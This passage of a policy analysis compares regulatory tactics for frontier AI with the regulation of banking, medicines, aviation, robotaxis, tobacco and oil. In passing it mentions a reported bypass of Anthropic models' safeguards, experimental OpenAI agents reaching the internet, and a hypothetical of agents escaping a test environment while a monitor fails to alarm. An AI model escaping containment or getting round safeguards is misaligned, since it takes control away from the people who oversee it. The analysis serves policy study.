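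Authorities can also open portals and issue forms before a duty begins. New York opened its registration portal seven weeks before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, while Congress was still debating whether to displace laws like it. This is a mild version of the tactic, since the legislature had already enacted the duty. The contents of a form can matter more than its timing. Where a statute leaves the details open, legal departments will build their record-keeping around the first form and resist later changes, including improvements, so a poor form issued in a hurry may be hard to replace.

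The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models came out in July 2025, three weeks before developers' duties began and more than a year before the Commission could fine anyone. By August 2026, the companies that had signed it had spent a year organising their safety work around it, which made it expensive to abandon. The Commission did not have to surprise anyone to gain this advantage, since roughly a thousand people and organisations, including the developers, had taken part in the drafting.

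### The California and Brussels effects

A rule becomes harder to reverse once firms follow it in places that never adopted it. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called the spread of strict standards from one jurisdiction to others the "California effect", after the state's car emission standards. Federal law lets California set stricter standards than the national ones and lets other states adopt them. More than a dozen have. Carmakers dislike building two versions of a car, and those that had already designed one for California had less reason to oppose the same rule elsewhere.

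The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argued that the EU can set standards for the world when five conditions hold:

1. Its market is too large for firms to give up.
2. It has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
3. It chooses strict rules.
4. The rules cover something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, unlike investment capital.
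5. Firms find it impractical or too expensive to follow different standards in different places.

The fifth condition is often decisive. When the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights under it to customers worldwide. Facebook faced the same law but was willing to run two systems, and it moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe onto terms governed by American law.

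Frontier AI meets this condition for only some duties. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a dangerous-capability test that it runs for the EU also covers the version it sells in Texas. A published safety framework is available to everyone. But a developer can send an incident report only to California's regulators. The EU's rules on testing should therefore spread further than its rules on reporting. Developers can also hold a product back from one market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

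Rules can also spread because legislators copy them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, compared nine frameworks for governing frontier AI and found that all of them include a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts have much the same structure as the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Each bill that passes makes it harder for a developer to fight the duty to publish a safety framework.

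However, CSIS also found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while the laws that passed mirrored what companies were already doing. California may have set the standard for other states, but it had largely taken that standard from the leading developers. Federal preemption can also undo an established state standard. The California effect got its name from the state's vehicle rules, but in June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions that revoked the federal permission for several of the newer ones.

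### The bank stress tests of 2009

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, American supervisors ordered the 19 largest bank holding companies to undergo a common stress test, which estimates how much a bank would lose if the economy got worse than expected and whether its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) would be enough. Supervisors published the results on 7 May, about ten weeks after the work began (Federal Reserve, 2009).

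The supervisors found that the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion over two years and that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. The ten had until 8 June to produce a plan and until 9 November to carry it out, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fed Banking Supervisors Offer Update on Capital Assessment* (2009). The Treasury was prepared to supply the money if private investors would not. By November the ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity, the Federal Reserve reported, although the car lender GMAC still needed government money to reach its target.

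Publishing the results came closer to a fait accompli than the evaluation itself, which was hardly one. Supervisors had examined banks for generations and were using an established power on an unusual scale. But examiners had always kept their findings about individual banks confidential, and once investors had read the results, a bank could not make them secret again. The Federal Reserve's official overview, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), explained that capital reassures a bank's depositors, creditors and trading partners. They could only be reassured if they knew how much capital the bank had. A bank that wanted to return to confidentiality after that would have had to explain what it wanted to hide from them.

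A bank that refused the test in the spring of 2009 would also have convinced its creditors that it was insolvent, so K, the harm from resisting, was enormous. The banks negotiated over the results instead. The Wall Street Journal reported that supervisors cut their estimate of Citigroup's shortfall from about $35 billion to $5.5 billion, partly because they agreed to count transactions that the bank had not yet completed.

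The practice lasted because Congress wrote it into law in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required yearly tests of the largest banks and publication of a summary. The limited consultation led banking associations to sue the Federal Reserve in December 2024. They argued that it had never let the public comment properly on the models and scenarios behind the tests. The Federal Reserve had announced the day before that it would seek comments on them.

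The Federal Reserve says that publishing the test results helped raise public confidence. This is hard to verify, because markets were already recovering by May and the government was supporting the banks in many other ways. The staffing is more instructive for AI regulators, because no authority responsible for frontier AI could now assemble a similar team. More than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts worked on the tests, and many of them already knew the banks' books.

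### The reporting order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence and demand information from it. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to report on the training, how they protected the model's weights and how the model had performed in adversarial tests.

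Imposing the reporting duty by executive order was quick, and the developers did not challenge it in court. But Republicans and parts of the industry considered it an overreach, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. These critics had good reason to wait, because the next president could cancel the duty without a lawsuit. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule for quarterly reports only in September 2024 and never finished it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

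The inequality explains this when applied to the president rather than to the firms. Trump was certain to succeed and only had to sign his name, so w was 1 and K was close to zero. Any benefit, even a purely political one, was enough. The firms had also invested little in reporting, so they had little reason to defend the duty.

One part of the order survived in state law. CSIS notes that state legislators took their computing thresholds from the order, and three states now use 10^26 operations to determine who is a frontier developer. Officials had already used that number and companies had already learned to calculate it, so California did not have to invent and defend a threshold of its own.

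The loss of the federal reports may also have contributed to export restrictions on Anthropic's models. The government imposed the restrictions in June 2026 after Amazon reported a way around the models' safeguards. A source told Axios that a shared scale for the severity of such weaknesses might have made the restrictions unnecessary. The 2023 order had required developers to report exactly this kind of test result, and another 17 months of reports might have produced such a scale.

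### Voluntary access and GPT-5.6

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, imposed no legal duty on developers. It told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", and would help it choose those partners. Under the order, nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a 90-day access period was considered in an earlier draft.

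The government already had some access to AI models. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments but had no permanent basis in law.

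Events then overtook the framework. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most capable models. Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed and first released the model to about 20 partners.

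Accounts differ on how much control officials had. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were participating. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had to approve each customer, which the company had not expected. Sam Altman's complaint supports Axios' account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that he called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI released the model widely in July.

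Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. Anthropic's situation was probably part of the reason OpenAI volunteered. A developer that expects to lose $100 million from a few weeks' delay will accept the delay if refusing carries more than a 10% risk of an export order that costs $1 billion, so the risk works as a threat even if nobody makes one. Mondaq likewise expects participation to be close to mandatory in practice.

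The framework was partly a fait accompli because of its timing. When officials finalised it at the beginning of August, the practice was already familiar, since the two leading developers had both released models with the government's informal consent. Schelling noted that an intruder who goes unchallenged sets a precedent and can acquire something like squatters' rights. OpenAI seems to have seen this danger, since it complied but said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the framework could become the foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

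Because the framework is informal, developers have no formal decision to challenge in court. The White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release of GPT-5.6. But if a developer refuses to cooperate, the government can only fall back on unrelated powers such as export controls. The framework is also hard for outsiders to assess. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official gave no details of its contents, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished in September. This secrecy offers little reassurance to developers who care about fair procedures, because neither their rivals nor the public can read the rules.

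### Firms that release first

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and in 2023 the EU "scrambled" to add them, as CSIS puts it. By then millions of Europeans were using the product. OpenAI may not have planned this, but it benefited as a government does when it acts first. Legislators were now deciding what conditions to attach to a product their voters liked, rather than whether to permit it.

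The legal scholars Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry (2017) studied companies whose business plans include changing the law. Uber was their leading example. It launched in cities whose taxi rules seemed to forbid its services, grew quickly and then asked its passengers to lobby the officials who objected. Pollman and Barry described the aim as growing "too big to ban". Each new passenger increased the political backlash that officials would face for enforcing the rules. This backlash is K in an inequality that describes the regulator's choice.

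A regulator can still reverse such a step if it acts quickly and has clear authority to do so. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. The authority might not have obtained these changes if it had only written to the company.

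Releasing a model's weights is much harder to reverse. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, an order to withdraw the model binds the developer but doesn't remove the copies. By the time the authority acts, V, the benefit it could gain by acting, may be almost nothing. Rules that apply after release are then of little use, so the authority needs to know about a model before it is released. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, which can be well before release.

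Companies can also set a precedent by limiting a release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before wider access. The June order then adopted a similar arrangement, in which trusted partners receive a model first. The government may have reached the idea independently, but a developer that wants a say in future rules has a reason to demonstrate a workable practice before officials design one.

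### When acting first is worth it

The best argument for acting first is that delay usually favours the firms. The EU took more than five years to go from the Commission's first proposal to having the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, and developers released several generations of models in that time. The banking supervisors, by contrast, had results in ten weeks. A duty already in force also produces evidence, so later debate about whether to keep it can draw on what the reports contained rather than on each side's predictions.

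However, an authority that skips consultation loses some of the goodwill that candid reports depend on. It also loses useful information, such as which questions on a form developers cannot answer. Haste can also weaken the rule, because an authority that wants to avoid a fight will choose a step too small to be worth fighting over, as the White House may have done when it settled on a voluntary period of 30 days. And if an official can take a step alone, a successor can often cancel it without anyone else's agreement. The 2023 order, for example, produced less than a year of compulsory reports.

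The stress tests lasted because undoing them soon required an act of Congress and because investors had come to rely on the results. A frontier AI regulator could try to create both conditions. DIGIT, for example, could publish a provisional incident form with an expiry date, use it for six months, and invite developers and outside researchers to criticise it. It could then adopt a corrected form as a permanent rule, after a consultation in which all participants had seen real reports. Developers would have built most of the necessary systems by then, and a court would find it harder to conclude that DIGIT had not consulted them.

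## How the tactics differ across industries

American bank supervisors could publish stress test results within ten weeks in 2009 because they already had authority over every bank and few banks could survive a loss of confidence. An AI regulator that copied their approach without those conditions might be sued and get no results. Whether a tactic works in another industry depends on how many firms there are, whether they need approval before they sell, whom they harm and how visible the harm is. It also depends on whether one firm's accident hurts the others, how much the regulator knows and how much the state needs the industry.

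### The features that decide which tactic works

Responsive enforcement works well in a small industry because it depends on repeated dealings with the same firms, but a small group of firms can also lobby together more easily. In an industry with thousands of firms, publicising a few penalties works better.

The need for approval before sale probably matters most, since it strengthens almost every tactic. The firm must produce the evidence and loses money every day that the evidence falls short, whereas without an approval rule officials must discover and prove a breach while the firm goes on selling. If a product would earn $2 million a day and the firm needs 60 days to complete a file that the regulator returned as incomplete, it loses $120 million in sales without a court case or fine. The firm will also listen to informal advice from the people who decide on its application, and it cannot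 release the product first and leave the regulator to react. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* quotes Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who noted that licensing is common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

Public pressure is strongest when a firm harms its own customers or workers. It is weaker when the victims are strangers, so larger legal penalties have to compensate. Pilots have an unusually personal reason to report hazards, because they are aboard if the aircraft crashes.

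Fines and outside watchdogs suit harm that outsiders can see, such as an explosion. If only the firm can see the harm, a heavy fine may mainly discourage the firm from reporting it. The regulator then depends on protected reporting, whistleblowers and its own access to records.

Firms police one another when an accident at one hurts them all, as nuclear operators did through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). When a rival's disaster would bring them customers instead, they have less reason to help the rival improve and more reason to report it to regulators.

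A regulator needs expertise to use persuasion and discretion. Without it, the regulator does better with precise duties that anyone can check. Even with licensing, how well the public is protected depends on the people who review the applications. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. By then two of these aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

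A state that depends on an industry cannot credibly threaten to close it. This weakens the most severe sanctions and makes narrower ones, such as suspending one product, more useful.

### Medicines: control of market entry

American drug regulation grew out of two disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people. Congress responded the next year by requiring manufacturers to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But if the agency didn't object, normally within 60 days, the firm could start selling.

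In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, considered the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. The company withdrew its application in March 1962, after doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. In October 1962, Congress required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe. Before then, a firm could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object before the review period ended. The new law made firms wait for the FDA's approval, however long the agency took.

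In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2007) argues that this veto gives the FDA far more influence than its resources would suggest. Most regulators can act only once a product is on the market. The FDA also has influence abroad, because drug companies everywhere want to sell in the United States, the industry's most profitable market.

In "Science and Politics at the FDA," a 2010 interview in *Pharmaceutical Executive*, Carpenter distinguished three kinds of power. Directive power lets the FDA order a company to do something, such as accept an inspection. Conceptual power lets it shape the methods a whole field uses, such as the three phases of clinical trials. Gatekeeping power comes from its veto over new drugs. Much of this power's effect is not publicly visible, because companies abandon promising drugs halfway through testing when they expect the FDA to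 refuse them.

Carpenter's main claim is that the FDA's reputation and its legal power support each other. According to Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he thinks the public values the agency because people believe it has kept them safe. Companies and doctors also see a fiercer side, and fear of it influences them even without a formal order. A firm's reputation can also influence officials. Carpenter suggested that Merck's reputation for scientific integrity may have swayed the FDA to approve the painkiller Vioxx despite early warning signs. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

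The FDA's record suggests that its power to reject drugs secures more compliance than its reputation does. Many sponsors ignored the duty to publish trial results while the agency imposed no fines, yet companies readily hand over trial data when they want approval. The agency and many of the firms are the same in both cases, but a firm that withholds data from an application cannot sell its drug. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, praised the history but found it less useful for explaining what motivates regulators.

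Carpenter acknowledges that when the FDA controls market entry, some patients may suffer or die while they wait for an effective drug. These patients are hard to identify, whereas the victims of a wrongly approved drug can blame the agency, so reviewers have reason to be too cautious. By 2010, Carpenter also thought that political appointments and reliance on fees from drug companies had damaged the FDA's reputation.

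For AI, the useful contrast is between firms that need a regulator's permission and firms that can break the rules and pay the fine. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes this point, arguing that rich technology companies often treat fines as a routine yearly expense.

### Aviation: confidential reporting

Aviation authorities license aircraft, airlines and pilots, but they learn little from licensing alone about the mistakes people make in routine operations. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, and all 92 people aboard died. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

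The FAA started a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in 1976 under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe hazards or mistakes, and NASA removes identifying details before it analyses the reports and shares what it learns. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA circular that sets out the current rules, describes NASA as a third party.

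People who report their own violations receive limited immunity. Rotor & Wing International, quoting the FAA's rules, explains that the agency may still find that a person broke a regulation, but will not fine them or suspend their certificate if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified or incompetent.
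3. The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

The authorities interpret these conditions strictly. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals, denied immunity for conduct that was neither deliberate nor, in its view, inadvertent. The five-year rule also stops careless pilots from using the waiver repeatedly. Reports of accidents or crimes are not confidential, and NASA forwards them to the responsible agencies with the names attached.

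For an ordinary slip, however, reporting removes the pilot's risk of a penalty. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the reduced penalty and the other losses from disclosure are both close to zero, so the pilot is better off reporting even when the chance of discovery is small.

The programme received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023 (106,087 for the year), according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. A more recent issue of NASA's *CALLBACK* newsletter puts the monthly figure above 10,000 and the total above 2.3 million.

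These numbers are a poor measure of how safe flying is. The monthly count in 2023 was 22 times the original figure, though flying had not become 22 times as dangerous. People choose whether to report, and immunity matters most to those who think the FAA may have noticed their mistake. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude on a controller's radar has a stronger reason to report than one whose error nobody saw. Officials can learn from the reports that a hazard exists and how people encountered it, but they need radar data, flight recorders and inspections to learn how common it is.

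AI regulators could copy aviation's neutral recipient for reports more easily than its immunity for those who report. NASA noted in a filing with the federal budget office that its reports come from individuals, not businesses. A pilot who reports a slip avoids a modest personal penalty, but a company could use the same immunity to escape the consequences of a large and profitable breach. Removing the name from a report also hides a pilot among hundreds of thousands, but it would not hide which of five developers had reported hundreds of agents escaping from a test environment.

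A confidential channel would therefore work best for engineers who report near misses, such as a monitor that failed to raise an alarm in a test. The state laws do not generally cover near misses. A body without enforcement powers, such as New York's new research centre, could receive the reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes near misses in the information that developers would share, and proposes that a developer receive its competitors' safety information only if it contributes its own. This condition gives companies a reason to take part without excusing any violation.

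### Automated vehicles: crash reports and a permit

American carmakers certify that an ordinary car meets the safety standards and can sell it without federal approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order a recall if the car proves unsafe, so the agency depends on information about what happens on the road.

On 29 June 2021, NHTSA ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving, or advanced driver assistance, which a human must supervise. The order applied if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, including those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian, and ten days to send an update. They had to report less serious crashes of automated systems monthly. Violators faced fines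 of about $23,000 a day, up to roughly $115 million for a related series of violations.

The first results showed that such data are hard to compare across manufacturers. In June 2022, NHTSA published reports of 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them reported by Tesla. Tesla had many cars with these systems on the road, and the cars sent it crash data automatically, while other manufacturers often had to wait for a customer complaint or a police report. NHTSA warned against using the figures to rank manufacturers.

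NHTSA amended the order in August 2021 and again in 2023, mostly to clarify it. A third amendment, effective June 2025, relaxed it considerably. Companies now had five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and they had to report less serious crashes of automated systems only if the damage exceeded $1,000. NHTSA said the changes would remove unnecessary paperwork, but they also reduced the evidence collected about driver assistance, the technology with the most reported crashes.

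The most important test of the order involved Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met officials the next day and tried to play a video of the crash, but did not mention the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video, and that staff had decided to show it without explaining it. The firm also criticised Cruise's "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging as well. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

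| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine, with prosecution deferred if Cruise met its terms |

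The fines totaled about $2.1 million and took up to 13 months, while the DMV acted in 22 days. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and within two months its chief executive had resigned and it had dismissed nine other leaders and about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. The company expected this to save more than $1 billion a year, so the fines totaled less than one day of those savings.

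The suspension was only one of the causes. Cruise had been losing a lot of money before the crash, and General Motors blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition. Even so, it is implausible that the fines had a similar effect. NHTSA's penalty was larger than the maximum for one violation of SB 53, but Cruise could have paid it and kept operating.

The Cruise case also shows how regulators benefit from sharing information. A human driver caused the first impact, and a full account might have left Cruise with only a recall and some bad publicity. Instead, Cruise gave several authorities an incomplete account, and one learned of the omission from another. The three states with frontier AI laws could likewise compare what a developer tells each of them.

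### Concealed risk in tobacco and energy

Cruise concealed the worst part of one crash for days, but some companies have hidden a danger for decades. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier AI. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), examined several earlier industries, including two in which firms knew much more about a risk than they admitted.

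Researchers had found strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. From 1954 the companies nevertheless paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. They lobbied for a mild one-sentence warning on cigarette packets, which became compulsory in 1966. They also lobbied against tougher proposals, such as a skull and crossbones in South Dakota. Weaker federal rules then displaced stronger state ones. Lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents, and in 1998 the four largest manufacturers agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

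In the energy industry, a 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Exxon's researchers later predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the climate risk, six months after an engineer told its task force that warming could halt world economic growth.

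Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a state should use the industry's expertise but have independent parties verify what firms say about risk. They stress that AI companies need not share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Their argument is also limited because two famous deceptions cannot show how often firms deceive. But the cases show that disclosure rules can miss the most important evidence, since warning-label rules did not require tobacco companies to reveal their research.

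Customers discipline a firm only if they can connect the harm to its product, so firms do not always protect their own customers. Tobacco companies kept selling to smokers, who were their main victims, because the disease took decades to appear and no single cigarette could be blamed.

The study's examples from cars and pesticides are more encouraging. Carmakers opposed compulsory seat belts, but a federal mandate in 1968 did not make cars unaffordable or unusable. Pesticide regulators combine fines with support for safer methods, and allow exemptions in emergencies. The early internet, by contrast, had no suitable regulation, though experts had pointed out its security flaws for years. In 1988 a student's experimental program got out of control and infected 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. The response fell to the courts, much as California turned to older laws after the attack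 on Hugging Face.

### Seven industries compared

The entries below describe the United States except where they mention the EU, and they simplify industries that vary a good deal internally.

| Industry | Firms | Approval before sale or operation | Main victims | Visibility of harm | Damage to other firms from one accident | Regulator's expertise | State's dependence | Main tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
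| Medicines | Hundreds | Yes, for each drug | Patients | Often delayed | Moderate | High | Moderate | Control of market entry |
| Aviation | Few aircraft makers, many airlines | Yes, for aircraft, airlines and pilots | Passengers and crew | Crashes obvious, near misses hidden | High | High, with help from manufacturers | High | Licensing and confidential reports |
| Automated vehicles | A few robotaxi operators | State permit in California | Passengers and other road users | Crashes visible, software faults hidden | Moderate | Growing | Low | Permit suspension, informed by crash reports |
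| Nuclear power | A few dozen operators | Yes, for each plant | Workers and neighbours | Meltdowns obvious, early faults hidden | Very high | High | High | Peer review, backed by the licence |
| Banking | Thousands, a few very large | Yes, a charter | Depositors, borrowers, taxpayers | Hidden until a crisis | Very high | High | Very high | Continuous supervision and stress tests |
| Chemicals | Thousands of plants | Permits for much pollution | Workers and neighbours | Explosions obvious, slow exposure hidden | Moderate | Moderate | Mostly local | Public disclosure, permits and inspection |
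| Frontier AI | A handful | None in the three states; none for models in the EU, which can restrict them | Mostly strangers, some customers | Mostly hidden inside firms | Uncertain, probably growing | Low to moderate | High in California | Reporting with lawsuits (states); escalating demands (EU) |

Every industry with a strong peer or confidential reporting system also has a licence that a public authority can take away. Pilots report to NASA, but the FAA can end their careers, and the nuclear regulator backed INPO's reviewers. Regulation of the chemical industry relies more on publicity, and researchers have the most reason to doubt what its firms report. Seven industries are too few to prove a rule, but they give regulators little reason to expect confidential reporting to work alone.

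### Where frontier AI fits

The automated vehicle industry is the closest match to frontier AI. In both industries, a few well-funded companies test software among people who never agreed to take part, and those companies hold most of the evidence when something goes wrong. Frontier AI also resembles nuclear power because it has few companies and their prospects are partly linked, since an accident at one could bring restrictions on all of them. Like banks, AI developers have opaque internal operations, and governments want them to prosper.

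None of the three American state frontier laws requires a safety approval before release, so the comparison with medicines fails there. Under SB 53, California is in a weaker position with developers than its DMV was with Cruise. Even if the laws did require approval, drug-style review would suit AI models poorly. A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, and the FDA's standard review takes about ten months. If a developer released a changed model every month, it would have ten versions waiting for a decision at once. The danger can also arise before release, as it did when OpenAI's experimental agents reached the internet.

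Aviation offers a better design for licensing AI developers. The FAA approves aircraft types and certifies each airline after examining its training, maintenance and management, but it does not approve every flight. A similar licence for AI developers could cover how a company contains experimental models, monitors them and handles incidents. It would remain valid when the models changed and would also cover models the company never sold. The regulator could suspend permission for one dangerous activity, such as running large groups of agents with internet access, without closing the company.

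Critics object that any licensing system gives officials too much power. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that licensing invites capture and political favouritism, and calls the FDA's approach undesirable for AI. But he thinks the federal government's informal controls may be worse. The export restrictions of June 2026 were so hard to apply that Anthropic had to shut down the affected models for everyone, and regained permission only through private negotiations. Londoño calls this a "licensing system in disguise", without published criteria or a way to appeal. His argument supports strict limits on a licensing authority more than it supports having no licensing, since governments have already shown they will improvise a licensing system in an emergency.

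In aviation, a pilot who hides a hazard may die from it, and an airline loses customers after a crash. Frontier AI developers have much less at stake when their models harm third parties, which limits the comparison. Confidential reporting can therefore supplement inspection and penalties for these developers, but it cannot replace them.

### The EU and the American states

AI models don't need the European Commission's approval, but the Commission can restrict them, which gives it something close to the DMV's power over Cruise. The Cruise case suggests that when a company conceals something serious, the Commission should quickly use interim measures instead of escalating step by step.

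The EU's leverage is limited because its restrictions affect only European sales. Carpenter attributes the FDA's worldwide influence to the size of the American market, and he told Pharmaceutical Executive that this influence would decline as other markets grew. By the same reasoning, a developer that earned 15% of its revenue in the EU would lose at most that share under a restriction, and it could keep developing the model elsewhere. The Commission therefore gains from coordinating with governments that have more control over the company.

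California, by contrast, has weaker sanctions but more direct authority over the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there, so a state permit could cover experiments that have no connection to the European market. Until the legislature creates one, the state's best approach is to seek a court order when a developer leaves something important out of a report.

New York's compulsory registration is closer to a licence. Legislators could let DIGIT suspend a developer's registration for knowingly filing a false or incomplete incident report. This would give DIGIT a sanction like the DMV's without requiring it to judge whether a model is safe. An office that is still hiring could apply that test, because it depends on comparing a report with the facts. Illinois could similarly treat a failed annual audit as grounds for closer supervision until the developer passes another.
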